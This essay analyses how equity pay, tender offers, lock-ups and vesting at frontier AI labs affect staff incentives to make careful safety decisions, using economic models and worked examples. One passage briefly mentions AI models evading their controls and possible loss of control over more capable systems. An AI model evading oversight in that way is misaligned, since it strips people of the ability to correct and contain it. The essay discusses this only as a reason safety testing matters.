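# Career horizons, share sales and long-term safety incentives at frontier AI companies

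## How staff at AI companies are paid in shares, and when shares become cash

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to receive shares or part of its profits. Anthropic's recorded stock-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

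Some of the people who receive this equity also decide how much safety work a model gets before release. Anthropic has told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Extra testing or a delayed launch takes money and time now, while the benefit, often an avoided accident, comes later. Shares give staff a financial reason to care about that later benefit. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab, even one that its own models did not cause, could bring public backlash and new regulation and so hurt its business (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). An employee who had already sold all their shares would lose nothing on them, so when staff can sell could affect the quality of their safety decisions.

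### What staff receive

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, called the exercise price. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, received 14 million options with an exercise price of $1.30 when he joined in 2024, and by the end of 2025 a share was worth $17.66, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the share price had fallen below $1.30, he would have gained nothing by exercising them.

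A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. The holder pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value even when the share price falls. Private companies often require both a period of service and a stock-market listing. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required four years' service and a listing.

OpenAI formerly gave staff equity in the form of profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits up to a cap. Sherwood News compared them to profit interest units, another equity-like form of pay. A holder whose PPUs had reached the cap gained nothing more by keeping them.

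Vesting is the process by which employees come to own the equity their company granted them, often over four years. Many vesting schedules begin with a cliff, a period (usually a year) during which nothing vests, so an employee who leaves before it ends keeps none of the grant. OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) attributes the change to competition with other labs for scarce engineers.

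### How equity turns into cash

Vested equity in a private company is not yet cash, and how easily and how soon it can be turned into cash is called its liquidity. Staff may owe tax on stock pay before they can sell any of it. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) names this problem as one reason companies arrange share sales.

In a tender offer, a private company lets staff sell shares at a set price. The buyers may be outside investors. In late 2024, for example, SoftBank offered about 400 current and former OpenAI employees $210 a share. The offer covered only restricted stock units (RSUs) that were more than two years old (Fortune, 2024). The company may also buy the shares itself, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

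The tax due at this point is large and depends on the instrument. RSUs may be taxed as ordinary income when the sale or listing happens, and employees often have to sell some of their shares immediately to cover the tax. Sellers of PPUs typically paid the lower capital gains tax, according to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for staff.

After a company goes public, a lock-up stops insiders from selling their shares for a period, traditionally 180 days. Lock-ups exist because a flood of insider shares could depress the price, and because new investors read quick insider sales as a lack of confidence. Companies have recently begun to release staff earlier, partly because staff want to sell, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and its founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year,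 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

A 10b5-1 plan is a written plan under US securities rules that fixes an insider's sales in advance. The insider must adopt it while unaware of important non-public information. Directors and officers must then wait 90 to 120 days before the first sale, and other staff must wait 30 days, according to the fact sheet on *Rule 10b5-1* from the SEC, the US markets regulator. An employee who has just learned of an undisclosed safety failure therefore cannot use a new plan to sell before the news is public, though sales she scheduled earlier can go ahead.

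### One grant at three companies

An invented example makes the instruments easier to compare. Hanna, a safety researcher, joins a lab on 1 January 2023 and has a say in when models are ready for release. The lab grants her 40,000 RSUs when a share is worth $10, so the grant is worth $400,000 on paper. A quarter of the RSUs meet the time condition on 1 January 2024, and 2,500 more do so every three months until 1 January 2027. The share price rises to $30 by January 2025, $40 by January 2026 and $50 by January 2027. The example assumes that tax takes 40% of each payout, and it leaves out further grants and tax on later gains.

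Suppose first that the lab stays private and arranges no share sales. In January 2027 Hanna has served her four years, and her RSUs are worth $2 million on paper, or $1.2 million after tax. She has received no cash from them because they also require a listing. Her contract lets her resign and keep the units for which she has served her time, but they still pay out only if the company lists.

Options would have made it harder for her to leave. If she had held options with an exercise price of $10 and resigned on 1 January 2025 with 20,000 of them vested, she would have had to pay $200,000 to buy the shares. She might also have owed $160,000 in tax on a paper gain of $400,000, even though nobody was offering to buy the shares. Option contracts often give people who leave only a few months to buy their shares.

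Now suppose the same lab holds a tender offer every 15 January from 2025. Staff may sell up to half of the vested units they still hold, provided the grant is at least two years old. The lab waives the listing condition for the units they sell. Hanna sells the maximum each year, which is 10,000 units. The price is $30 at the first sale, $40 at the second and $50 at the third, so she receives $180,000, $240,000 and $300,000 after tax. After the third sale she still has 10,000 units.

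In the last version the lab makes no tender offers and lists on 1 July 2025 at $35 a share. Hanna has met the time condition on 25,000 units by then, and the listing satisfies the other condition on all of them at once. She gives up 10,000 shares for tax and keeps 15,000. The selling rules resemble those that Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* described for Anthropic's staff in November 2026:

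- On the day of the listing she may sell 10%, which is 1,500 shares at $35, or $52,500.
- After the first quarterly results, on 14 August, she may sell another 35%, which is 5,250 shares at $35, or $183,750.
- For the rest she needs a 10b5-1 plan. She adopts one on 14 November, waits the sixty days that her company demands, and sells the remaining 8,250 shares between January and March 2026 at $40, for $330,000.

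Under the plan, the employee also sells each later batch of shares soon after it vests, at $40 a share throughout 2026. By the end of January 2027, only the newest batch remains, which is 1,500 shares after tax.

| Hanna on 31 January 2027 | Private, no share sales | Private, yearly tender offers | Listed since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received, after tax | $0 | $720,000 | about $866,000 |
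| Value of what she still holds, after tax | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Her loss if the share price then halves | $600,000 | $150,000 | $37,500 |

The employee has the same job, grant and four years of service in every column, but an accident in February 2027 that halved the share price would cost her sixteen times as much at the lab without share sales as at the listed one. The gap is probably smaller for real employees, because companies usually give staff further grants and people do not sell every share they are allowed to. Financial Express notes that a lock-up schedule shows when shares become eligible for sale, not how many will be sold.

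The table also doesn't show how a safety problem could affect when Hanna gets her money. At the lab without share sales, she can't get any of her $1.2 million until the company lists, so a safety problem that delayed the listing by a year would also delay her money by a year. At the listed lab, a delayed model launch could lower the share price but could not postpone her right to sell.

### Three clocks

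People discussing short-termism at AI companies tend to confuse three lengths of time: how long a person stays in the job, how long their money stays in the company, and how long their reputation depends on what the company does.

Staff can leave a lab and keep a large financial stake in it, or stay for years with a small one. Hanna could leave the lab without share sales in January 2025 and still hold 20,000 units years later, with their value depending on how the lab does. She could also stay at the listed lab for a decade and have almost no exposure to its share price beyond her latest grant. Real terms produce both patterns. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that former employees with at least two years at OpenAI could take part in a planned 2025 staff sale of about $6 billion of shares. Anthropic's staged lock-up also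 covers former staff. Because people can keep shares after they leave, a short stay at a lab is weak evidence of a short financial stake.

A tender offer can lead staff to stay longer at a company while owning less of it. Clark described such sales as an important tool for keeping staff, at a time when Meta was offering huge salaries to people at OpenAI and other start-ups.

Reputation may be the longest-lasting incentive, since a researcher who approved a release that later went badly wrong carries that into future jobs, whether or not she kept any shares. Its strength depends on whether outsiders can find out who approved what, and release decisions are often not visible outside the company. It also depends on what the next employer admires. A record of shipping quickly may help a career more than a record of holding releases back, at least until something goes wrong.

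Founders' shares can also give them control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, describes a class of shares that gives its seven co-founders together 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no economic rights. These votes do not shrink as the founders move their wealth out of the company, so founders can keep their say over safety while having less money at stake in the outcome.

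### Two opposing hypotheses

One view is that getting cash early weakens safety incentives. Hanna at the listed lab has little money to lose from an accident in 2028, so she has less reason to refuse when a manager asks her to accept a less thorough round of testing in 2027. Her next grant would still tie her to the next few years, but the harm may take longer than that to appear. Economists have raised much the same concern in formal models of managers who can sell early or will soon leave.

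On the other view, early cash does the reverse. A person whose whole fortune depends on a listing has a strong reason to avoid anything that might delay it, including awkward test results and public quarrels. Resigning in protest is also expensive for her. With $720,000 in the bank, Hanna can say no, and resign if she must. Some remarks from people in the private-share market are consistent with this view, though they concern pressure on companies and do not mention safety. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-markets data firm Caplight, said that once staff have been fully vested for a while "you start to feel a lot of pressure to provide liquidity". Ken Smythe of Next Round Capital, a firm that deals in such shares, called tender offers "just a release valve" (Wilson reports both). Smythe also said that staff sales do not remove the company's own incentive to list, which weakens the case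 for early cash. Wilson notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic need a listing to pay for computing.

The first hypothesis assumes that carelessness lowers the share price while the employee still holds shares. If investors mostly reward fast releases, and most of the damage from an accident falls on people outside the company, then a large stake held for a long time gives Hanna a reason to hurry, and selling it would, if anything, make her more cautious. The second hypothesis assumes that people who have money will use their freedom to object, but only some of them will.

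The hypotheses predict different timing. If early cash weakens decision-makers' stake in the company, they should accept more risk after they have sold shares. If it relieves pressure, haste should be more common before a payout, and objections and resignations more common after it. Both could easily be true of the same person in successive years. Resignations will be especially hard to interpret, because a researcher who leaves two months after a tender offer fits either hypothesis, since the money makes it easier both to resign in protest and to stop working.

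## What economic models predict when people can sell early or leave

The horizon problem is economists' term for a manager's tendency to neglect spending that pays off only after she has left or sold her shares.

An employee holds $10 million of shares in a lab and has a say over a safety measure, such as two more months of testing before a release. The delay costs revenue, so the share price falls by 2% at once. The testing also removes a 10% chance that an accident three years later will halve the price. This is worth 5% of the price on average, so shareholders as a group gain from the measure.

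If she keeps all her shares, she loses $200,000 now and gains an expected $500,000 by year three, which leaves her $300,000 ahead. Suppose instead that she will sell 80% of them after the decision and before year three. She still loses $200,000, because she sells at the lower price, but she collects the later gain only on the $2 million of shares she keeps. That gain is $100,000, so the measure costs her $100,000 overall. She breaks even if she still holds 40% of her shares in year three, which is the 2% cost divided by the 5% gain. In general, the measure pays for her if

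*h* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *h* is the fraction of her shares that she will still hold when the accident might happen, *p* is the probability that the measure removes, *L* is the fall in price that an accident would cause, and *c* is the immediate cost to the price.

Sales that she completed before the decision have a different effect. They shrink the immediate loss as well as the later gain.

| The employee's position | Loss from the 2% fall | Expected gain by year three | Net effect of the measure on her |
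|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all $10 million | $200,000 | $500,000 | +$300,000 |
| Will sell 80% between the decision and year three | $200,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Sold 80% before the decision | $40,000 | $100,000 | +$60,000 |

Past sales therefore reduce her interest in the measure, but only planned sales can give her a financial reason to oppose it. By this calculation, the financial pressure to skip the measure is greatest in the months before a tender offer or a listing. It eases afterwards, although someone who has sold most of her shares still has less to gain from the measure than someone who never sells.

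### What the buyers know

The horizon problem in this example depends on buyers not seeing the risk. If they knew about the 10% chance of an accident, they would pay 5% less for the shares without the measure. Adopting it would then raise the price by 3% on balance, and the employee would gain $300,000 whether she sold the next day or waited three years.

Buyers need only partial knowledge of the risk for her to gain from the measure. If they allow for a quarter of the risk, she breaks even, and if they allow for more, she gains. At a quarter, the measure lowers the price of the $8 million of shares she sells by 0.75%, or $60,000, and raises the expected value of the $2 million she keeps by 3%, also $60,000.

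Buyers can learn from Anthropic's warning to investors that serious incidents are a risk, but not whether a lab cut short the tests on a particular model. The staff who know that are among the sellers. If the company itself buys the shares at too high a price, the remaining shareholders bear the loss.

Full disclosure might not solve the problem if investors disagree about what the facts mean. *Executive compensation and short-termist behaviour in speculative markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) models a market where investors hold different beliefs and pessimists cannot easily sell short (bet on a fall in the price). A share's price then includes the value of the option to sell it later to somebody more optimistic.

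Suppose every investor thinks today that a share is worth $100 in the long run. Next year, half of them will read some news as good and value the share at $120, while the other half will value it at $80. Investors don't yet know which half they will be in. The optimists will set next year's price, because the pessimists can only stay out of the market. An investor will therefore pay up to $120 today for a share he thinks is worth $100. If the manager rushes out an impressive release that lowers the long-run value to $95 but widens the disagreement from $20 to $30 on each side, the price rises from $120 to $125.

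Shareholders who intend to sell soon would welcome that release. Bolton and colleagues found that the best contract for shareholders may reward short-term share performance at the expense of long-run value. The problem is then harder to fix, because a board that acts for such shareholders has no reason to lengthen the manager's horizon. People disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, so the model's assumption that investors hold different beliefs fits lab shares fairly well.

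Some evidence from listed companies supports the model. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, studied Regulation SHO, a US rule change that removed limits on short selling for reasons unrelated to executive pay. Companies gave their chief executives weaker short-term incentives afterwards, as the model predicts. This finding concerns how boards write contracts and doesn't show that managers then took better care of the long run. Private shares are hard to sell short, so a stock-market listing could weaken this distortion while also letting staff sell.

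### Pay that continues to vest after departure

If early selling causes the problem, one remedy is to delay it. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, worked out how long the delay should be. In their model, a chief executive dislikes risk, can save privately, and works for a fixed number of periods before retiring. She chooses how hard to work, and she can also raise the company's return now by reducing its return some periods later. In one of their examples, investing in a factory's safety pays off only if there is a disaster, so a manager who scraps the investment looks better until one happens.

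If an executive cannot raise current returns at the expense of later ones, the cheapest contract stops linking her income to the company's returns when she retires, because she can no longer affect them. If she can, the contract must keep that link after she leaves for as long as the damage could stay hidden.

In one of the paper's numerical cases, the executive works for three periods, lives for two more, and can raise each period's return at the expense of the next. If each period is a year, a 1% higher return in her last working year raises her pay by a third of a percent in that year and in each of her two retirement years, or 1% in total. The paper leaves the size of the trade-off between years general, so suppose that cutting safety spending raises the last working year's return by 0.8% and lowers the following year's by 1%. To cancel her 0.8% gain from the cut, the contract has to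 respond to the 1% fall by reducing her pay by 0.4% in each retirement year. If her pay stopped depending on the company when she left, she would keep the whole 0.8%.

For a risk that could stay hidden for three years, as in the $10 million example, the rule implies three years of exposure after leaving. Many staff who leave labs keep shares, but they can usually sell them at the next opportunity, which the model's contract forbids. The model's executive also cannot quit or be fired. Edmans and colleagues note that in practice someone who left early would forfeit part of the money, which would make it more expensive to resign over a safety dispute. They also found that longer vesting is not always more efficient, partly because the company must pay the executive for the extra risk she carries.

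### People whose next job matters more than their shares

Some employees expect to leave within a few years and care more about their next job than about their equity. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models the incentives of a worker with no shares or bonus. At the start, neither the worker nor employers know how able the worker is. Employers learn about ability by watching output, and each year they pay what they expect the worker to produce. Good results today therefore raise future wages, a link that Holmström called an "implicit contract". Economists call this incentive "career concerns".

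Career concerns are strongest early on. If employers' initial uncertainty about a newcomer's ability is as large as the yearly effect of luck on output, they will revise their estimate by half of any surprise in the first year, a third in the second and an eleventh in the tenth. In equilibrium, employers expect newcomers to push themselves and so aren't fooled, but a newcomer who doesn't push herself will look less able than she is. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected mathematical errors in this part of the original paper, which did not change the results qualitatively.

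Holmström concluded that career motives can do harm as well as good, depending on how closely the things that raise a worker's market value match the things that earn the company money. The match is poor for safety work, because employers can see a popular release within weeks but cannot see an accident that was prevented. If an accident happens three years later, the person who approved the release may already work elsewhere. How much a researcher's reputation depends on safety decisions is an empirical question that the model does not settle. The model does imply that short tenures can distort decisions even at a lab where nobody owns shares, and that having enough money to stop working removes both the good and the bad effects of career concerns.

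### Rewarding late success and tolerating early failure

Some safety work consists of trying methods that may not work, such as a new way of testing models for dangerous behaviour. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyses how to pay people for such work. In its model, an agent works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The agent can shirk, repeat a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new one with an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success would show that it is better than the old one.

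Suppose the conventional method succeeds 50% of the time. The new method has a 40% chance of success in the first period, and if it succeeds, the estimate of its chance rises to 80%. An agent who tries the new method will continue with it after a success and return to the conventional one after a failure. Her chance of success in the second period is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62%. She can expect 1.02 successes over the two periods, compared with 1.00 from using the conventional method twice, so the new method is worth trying.

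A $100,000 bonus for success in the first period is worth $50,000 to an agent who uses the old method and $40,000 to one who tries the new method. The same bonus for success in the second period is worth $50,000 with the old method and $62,000 with the new one. Early rewards therefore encourage people to stick with what already works, while late rewards encourage them to look for something better.

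Manso showed that the best contract for motivating innovation tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays for long-term success. Under it, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. He also found that job security and a commitment to long-term pay are essential. His proposals for executives include stock options that vest slowly.

By this argument, an employee who can sell after two years at a price that depends on how well the lab's products are doing has something like a first-period bonus. But the model applies to exploration of any kind, so a contract that tolerates early failure could encourage a team to try a risky new training method just as much as a new safety test. The reward at the end also requires a success that somebody can observe, and safety work often doesn't produce one.

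Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The 379 participants each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, price, lemonade colour and amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager described a fairly profitable strategy in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell at the school, but finding it also meant changing several other choices. Sessions lasted about an hour and participants earned $24 on average.

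The researchers randomly assigned the participants to different pay schemes, set in an experimental currency worth one cent a unit.

| Pay scheme | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 units a period | 60% | about 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | about 40% |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 only | 82% | about 80% |
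| The same, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are below 800 units | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment of 250 units if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

People whose pay depended only on later results explored the most and made the highest average profits, 111 units a period against 96 for those who shared profits throughout. Those on a fixed wage were at least as good at finding the school as those who shared profits throughout, and probably somewhat better. But they put in less effort, spending 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the two profit-sharing groups. An employee who has sold all her shares is in roughly the same position as the fixed-wage group. The experiment suggests she might be freer to try things than a colleague whose pay depends on immediate results, and less careful than one whose pay depends on later results.

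The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of delayed pay, and compensation restored part of it. The evidence that compensation helped is weaker, because the last two figures in the right-hand column leave out participants whose games had ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's choice at period 10, the difference between the groups with and without compensation was no longer statistically significant.

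The experiment is good evidence that the timing of pay changes how people search for a better strategy, because participants were randomly assigned to pay schemes. It doesn't test safety decisions directly. Participants couldn't harm anyone else, sell a stake or take another job, and the designers made sure that a better strategy existed.

### Why early cash might make people more careful

The threat of dismissal matters at labs because staff lose their unvested equity when they leave. In the earlier example, Hanna had 20,000 unvested units in January 2025, worth $600,000 before tax at $30 each, so an argument with her manager that led to dismissal could cost her that much. Faster vesting reduces the amount at stake. A tender offer usually doesn't, because it covers vested equity, but the cash makes dismissal easier to bear, much as the compensation payment did in the experiment.

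A given amount of money also matters less to wealthier people. Economists often assume that the same percentage change in wealth matters equally to everyone. An employee who loses a $200,000 grant for opposing a release loses 20% of her wealth if she has $1 million and 2% if she has $10 million. On that assumption, the loss matters about eleven times as much in the first case.

The effect of diversification, or spreading one's wealth beyond one company, is harder to judge. Edmans and colleagues cite several models in which early vesting is sometimes desirable because it lets an executive sell shares and reduce her risk. In two of them, this encourages her to take on risky projects that are good for the company. Whether diversifying also makes her more careful about safety depends on where the risk to the share price comes from.

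In the $10 million example, the risk comes from neglecting safety. Under the same assumption about wealth, an employee who owns nothing but her shares would give up about $670,000 to remove the 10% chance that they halve in value. If she had already sold 80% of them for cash, she would give up only about $105,000. Diversifying therefore greatly reduces her financial incentive to prevent the accident.

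The result can reverse when the careful choice is financially riskier. Suppose an extra test has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw that investors would otherwise not learn about, halving the share price, and a 90% chance of reassuring them, raising it by 7%. The test raises the price by 1.3% on average. An employee whose entire $10 million is in shares would still oppose it, because the risk makes it as bad for her as a certain loss of about $84,000. If she held 80% in cash, she would favour the test, which would be worth about $20,000 to her.

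Edmans and colleagues' contract would let an executive diversify without cashing out. It keeps the executive's shares and cash in one account. When the share price rises, some shares are converted to cash, which stays in the account. If the price later falls, some of that cash goes back into shares. In an ordinary tender offer, staff who sell shares also diversify, but they receive the cash themselves.

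### The facts that decide the direction

Whether early cash makes staff more or less careful depends first on how much of an accident's cost would fall on the company. If the accident in the original example would lower the price by only 10%, because most of the damage would fall on outsiders, removing the risk is worth 1% of the price and still costs 2%. An employee who keeps all her shares then loses $100,000 from the measure, while one who sold 80% before the decision loses only $20,000. In that case early sales favour caution. (Human extinction needs separate treatment, since no shareholder would be left to benefit from having prevented it.)

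If the company would bear enough of the cost to make the measure worthwhile for shareholders, an outsider would next want to know what fraction of their shares the decision-makers will still hold when the damage would appear, even if they have left by then. That fraction matters only to the extent that buyers miss the risk, so the outsider would also want to know what the company tells buyers about its safety tests and whether pessimists can bet against the shares.

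People who already want to object are also affected by how much unvested equity they would lose if dismissed and whether future employers could find out that they had objected. Early cash helps them most when dismissal would cost them a lot and the objection would stay private, because they could not then gain a reputation that would make up for the lost money.

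## What personal shareholdings change when the risk is human extinction

When an accident lowers the share price, an employee loses money only on the shares she still holds. Extinction would also make the cash from her earlier sales useless. The newsletter thezvi made the same point about Anthropic's securities, writing that its stock and bonds "perform identically" if the company kills everyone.

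When a decision carries a risk of human extinction, the date on which staff can sell their shares is largely irrelevant, but the size of their stake can still matter. Someone with a say over a dangerous release already stands to lose her life and her family, so whether she has already sold her shares makes little difference to her potential loss. A larger stake, however, brings a larger reward if she takes the risk and everyone survives.

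### Why the date of sale mostly drops out

In the earlier break-even example, an employee who planned to sell most of her shares had a financial reason to skip a safety measure, because the buyers would bear most of the later loss. Selling shares cannot pass on the loss from extinction. Suppose a faster release schedule raises the share price by 5% at once and adds a small chance that everyone dies three years later. If everyone survives, an employee who sells straight after the rise and one who keeps her shares both gain 5%. If everyone dies, neither has anything. Both therefore have the same financial reason to choose the faster schedule.

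One advantage of selling early is that a shareholder can spend the money before the disaster. If she sees a 1% chance of extinction before she could sell, unsold shares are worth about 1% less to her than cash. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A shareholder who held that view, and could not sell until the danger had passed, would value her shares at 10% to 25% less than cash. That is a good reason to want an early sale, but it only modestly changes what she would earn by adding a little more risk.

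Some precautions reduce the risk of both ordinary accidents and extinction. A test that catches a model evading its controls may prevent a break-in at another company this year and loss of control over a far more capable model later. If staff skip the test because they expect to sell their shares before an ordinary accident happens, they also raise the risk of extinction. The sale date is irrelevant only for precautions that guard solely against extinction.

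### How much risk a $40 million stake would justify

Take an employee aged 40 who expects to live another 40 years and whose whole wealth is $40 million in shares. A faster schedule would raise their value by 5%, or $2 million, and add some chance that everyone dies soon afterwards. Suppose for now that she cares only about herself. The largest added chance of death she would accept depends on how she values her life against money.

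US regulators' standard figure for this is the value of a statistical life, which the think tank R Street describes as what people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that rate, an average person would pay about $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Dividing the employee's $2 million gain by $14.2 million gives an acceptable added risk of 14%.

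At the official figure of $14.2 million per life, an extra $2 million would compensate someone for a roughly one-in-seven chance of death. Those odds are only slightly better than in Russian roulette, and few people with $40 million would play it for another $2 million. The method fails partly because the official figure is a rate for small risks. Applied to large ones, it implies that a person would accept certain death for $14.2 million, although she could never spend the money. The figure also describes someone of average means, whose life an extra $2 million would change far more than that of someone who already has $40 million.

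A better method uses a utility function, a formula for how much a year of life is worth at each level of spending. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the value of being dead at zero. He estimates that an average American, who spends about $40,000 a year, values a year of life at six times that amount. Two of his functions fit this estimate, where *c* is a person's spending as a multiple of the average:

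- Logarithmic: *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*. Every doubling of spending adds the same amount.
- Bounded: *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. Extra money soon adds very little, and no amount of it can raise the total above 7.

If the employee spreads her $40 million evenly over 40 years, she spends $1 million a year, or 25 times the average. (This ignores tax, interest and her salary.) The added risk *d* at which she breaks even is

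*d* = 1 − *u*(*c*) / *u*(1.05*c*)

With the logarithmic function, the extra money raises the value of each year from 9.219 to 9.268, so she would accept an added risk of death of up to 0.53%. With the bounded function, the value rises only from 6.9600 to 6.9619, so she would accept at most 0.027%, or about 1 in 3,700. Even an offer of unlimited wealth would raise that limit only to 0.57%.

Most of the gap between 14% and these answers comes from her wealth. The logarithmic function implies that she values her remaining life at about $370 million. Dividing $2 million by that figure gives 0.54%, almost the same result as the full calculation.

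The table shows the largest added risk of death that four employees would accept in return for the 5% rise.

| What she owns | Gain from moving faster | Using the official value of life | Logarithmic function | Bounded function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million in shares | $2 million | 14% | 0.53% | 0.027% |
| $8 million in shares, $32 million in cash | $400,000 | 2.8% | 0.11% | 0.006% |
| $40 million in cash | $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
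| $4 million in shares | $200,000 | 1.4% | 0.70% | 0.29% |

Among the three employees with $40 million, those with more of it in shares would accept more risk. If the faster schedule adds a 0.01% chance of extinction, then under the bounded function the employee who holds only shares would go ahead, while the one who had already sold 80% of her shares would refuse. Selling before the decision therefore makes an employee more cautious here, because it reduces what she gains from the faster schedule but not the risk to her own life.

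The richest staff aren't necessarily the most willing to take risks. Under either function, the employee with $4 million in shares would accept more risk than the one with $40 million, because the money matters more to her. A larger stake makes a person more willing to take risks when it is small compared with her other wealth, but once it is most of what she owns, increasing it mainly makes her richer and so more careful with her life.

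Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% covers everything that AI might do, whereas the limits in the table apply to the risk that one decision adds, so the two are not comparable. A person could believe the total risk is high and still think that her own lab's schedule changes it very little, for instance because competitors would build the same systems anyway.

### What Jones's models say about wealth and risk

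Jones, an economist at Stanford, designed his functions to study how long society as a whole should keep using AI. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off. In this model, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk.

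With the logarithmic function, society stops using the AI after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. With the bounded function, it stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% accumulated risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the value of life at which society should stop falls to five times consumption. Life is already worth six times consumption, so society should not use the AI at all.

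Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to take such gambles. On the same terms, with a 1% yearly risk, the employee who spends $1 million a year would stop after about eight years under the logarithmic function, while an average American would continue for 40. Under the bounded function, the employee would refuse from the start.

It is unclear how quickly extra money loses its value to real decision-makers, and the answer changes the extinction risk that a holder of $40 million in shares would accept by a factor of about twenty. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) offers a guess beside the one-in-three result: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Extra money may also keep its value longer for someone who wants to give it away or start another company than for someone who only wants to spend it. On the other hand, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall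 Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* argues that shares could be worthless even if AI goes extremely well, because money itself might stop mattering. The shares would then pay off only in less extreme futures, and the reward for moving fast would be smaller than the table suggests.

In these models, longer life is a much stronger reason to accept risk than money is. With the bounded utility function, Jones finds that society should accept a one-time extinction risk of 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth, but 29% if AI would also halve the yearly death rate. A decision-maker who expects AI to cure the diseases that would otherwise kill her would gain those extra years even if she owned no shares, so her employer cannot remove that motive for haste by changing when her equity vests.

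### Disasters that leave survivors

The horizon problem returns if the disaster is bankruptcy instead of extinction. Suppose the faster schedule still raises the value of the employee's $40 million stake to $42 million, but now adds an 8% chance that an accident three years later bankrupts the company and leaves her physically unharmed. She gains $2 million if she sells right after the rise, but loses $1.4 million on average if she keeps her shares.

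An 8% chance of extinction would deter her in either case, since it is far above her limit under both functions. Staff who can sell early therefore have the most reason to be careless about disasters large enough to ruin the company but too small to threaten them personally.

Even staff who never sell their shares have no financial reason to care about all the damage from such a disaster. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.61 trillion after its second day of trading, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?*. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, about 113,000 deaths would equal that amount. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares, so deaths beyond that number would not add to their financial loss. Nor could anyone rely on insurance to cover the remaining harm. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance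 industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Harm to other people, now and later

The employee in the calculation cares only about herself. If she minded the deaths of a partner and two children as much as her own, and the extra money still benefited only her, her limit with the logarithmic function would fall from 0.53% to 0.13%. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.53% chance of extinction means an expected 42 million deaths, mostly of strangers, and even the 0.027% limit means about 2 million. A wholly selfish person could accept either risk for $2 million while being very careful with her own life by ordinary standards.

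Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, describes the AI labs' externalities, the costs their decisions impose on others, as huge. He reasons that an average American who cares only about herself, and whose life is valued at $10 million, would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. In his main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over ten years and spending could remove up to half of it. Society should then spend 15.8% of its income on reducing the risk, even if it places no value on future generations. The result depends on how well the spending works, and in a third of his simulations the best amount to spend is zero.

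A lab has much less reason than society to spend on precautions, because it would pay for them itself while everyone alive shared the protection. Jones expects the outcome without government intervention to be inefficient, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Longer vesting would not close this gap, because staff would share in the company's gains and losses for longer, but most of the loss from extinction would still fall on outsiders. Anthropic's prospectus reflects the same division between investors and outsiders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

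Even the selfish motive to avoid extinction is weaker if extinction is further away. If it would come in 30 years, the 40-year-old employee would lose only the last ten years of her expected life. With the logarithmic function, she would then accept an added risk of up to 2.1%, four times what she would accept if extinction were immediate. If she also gives each future year 5% less weight than the year before, she would accept up to about 5%. She would have spent most of her fortune by then, so extinction would take little of it.

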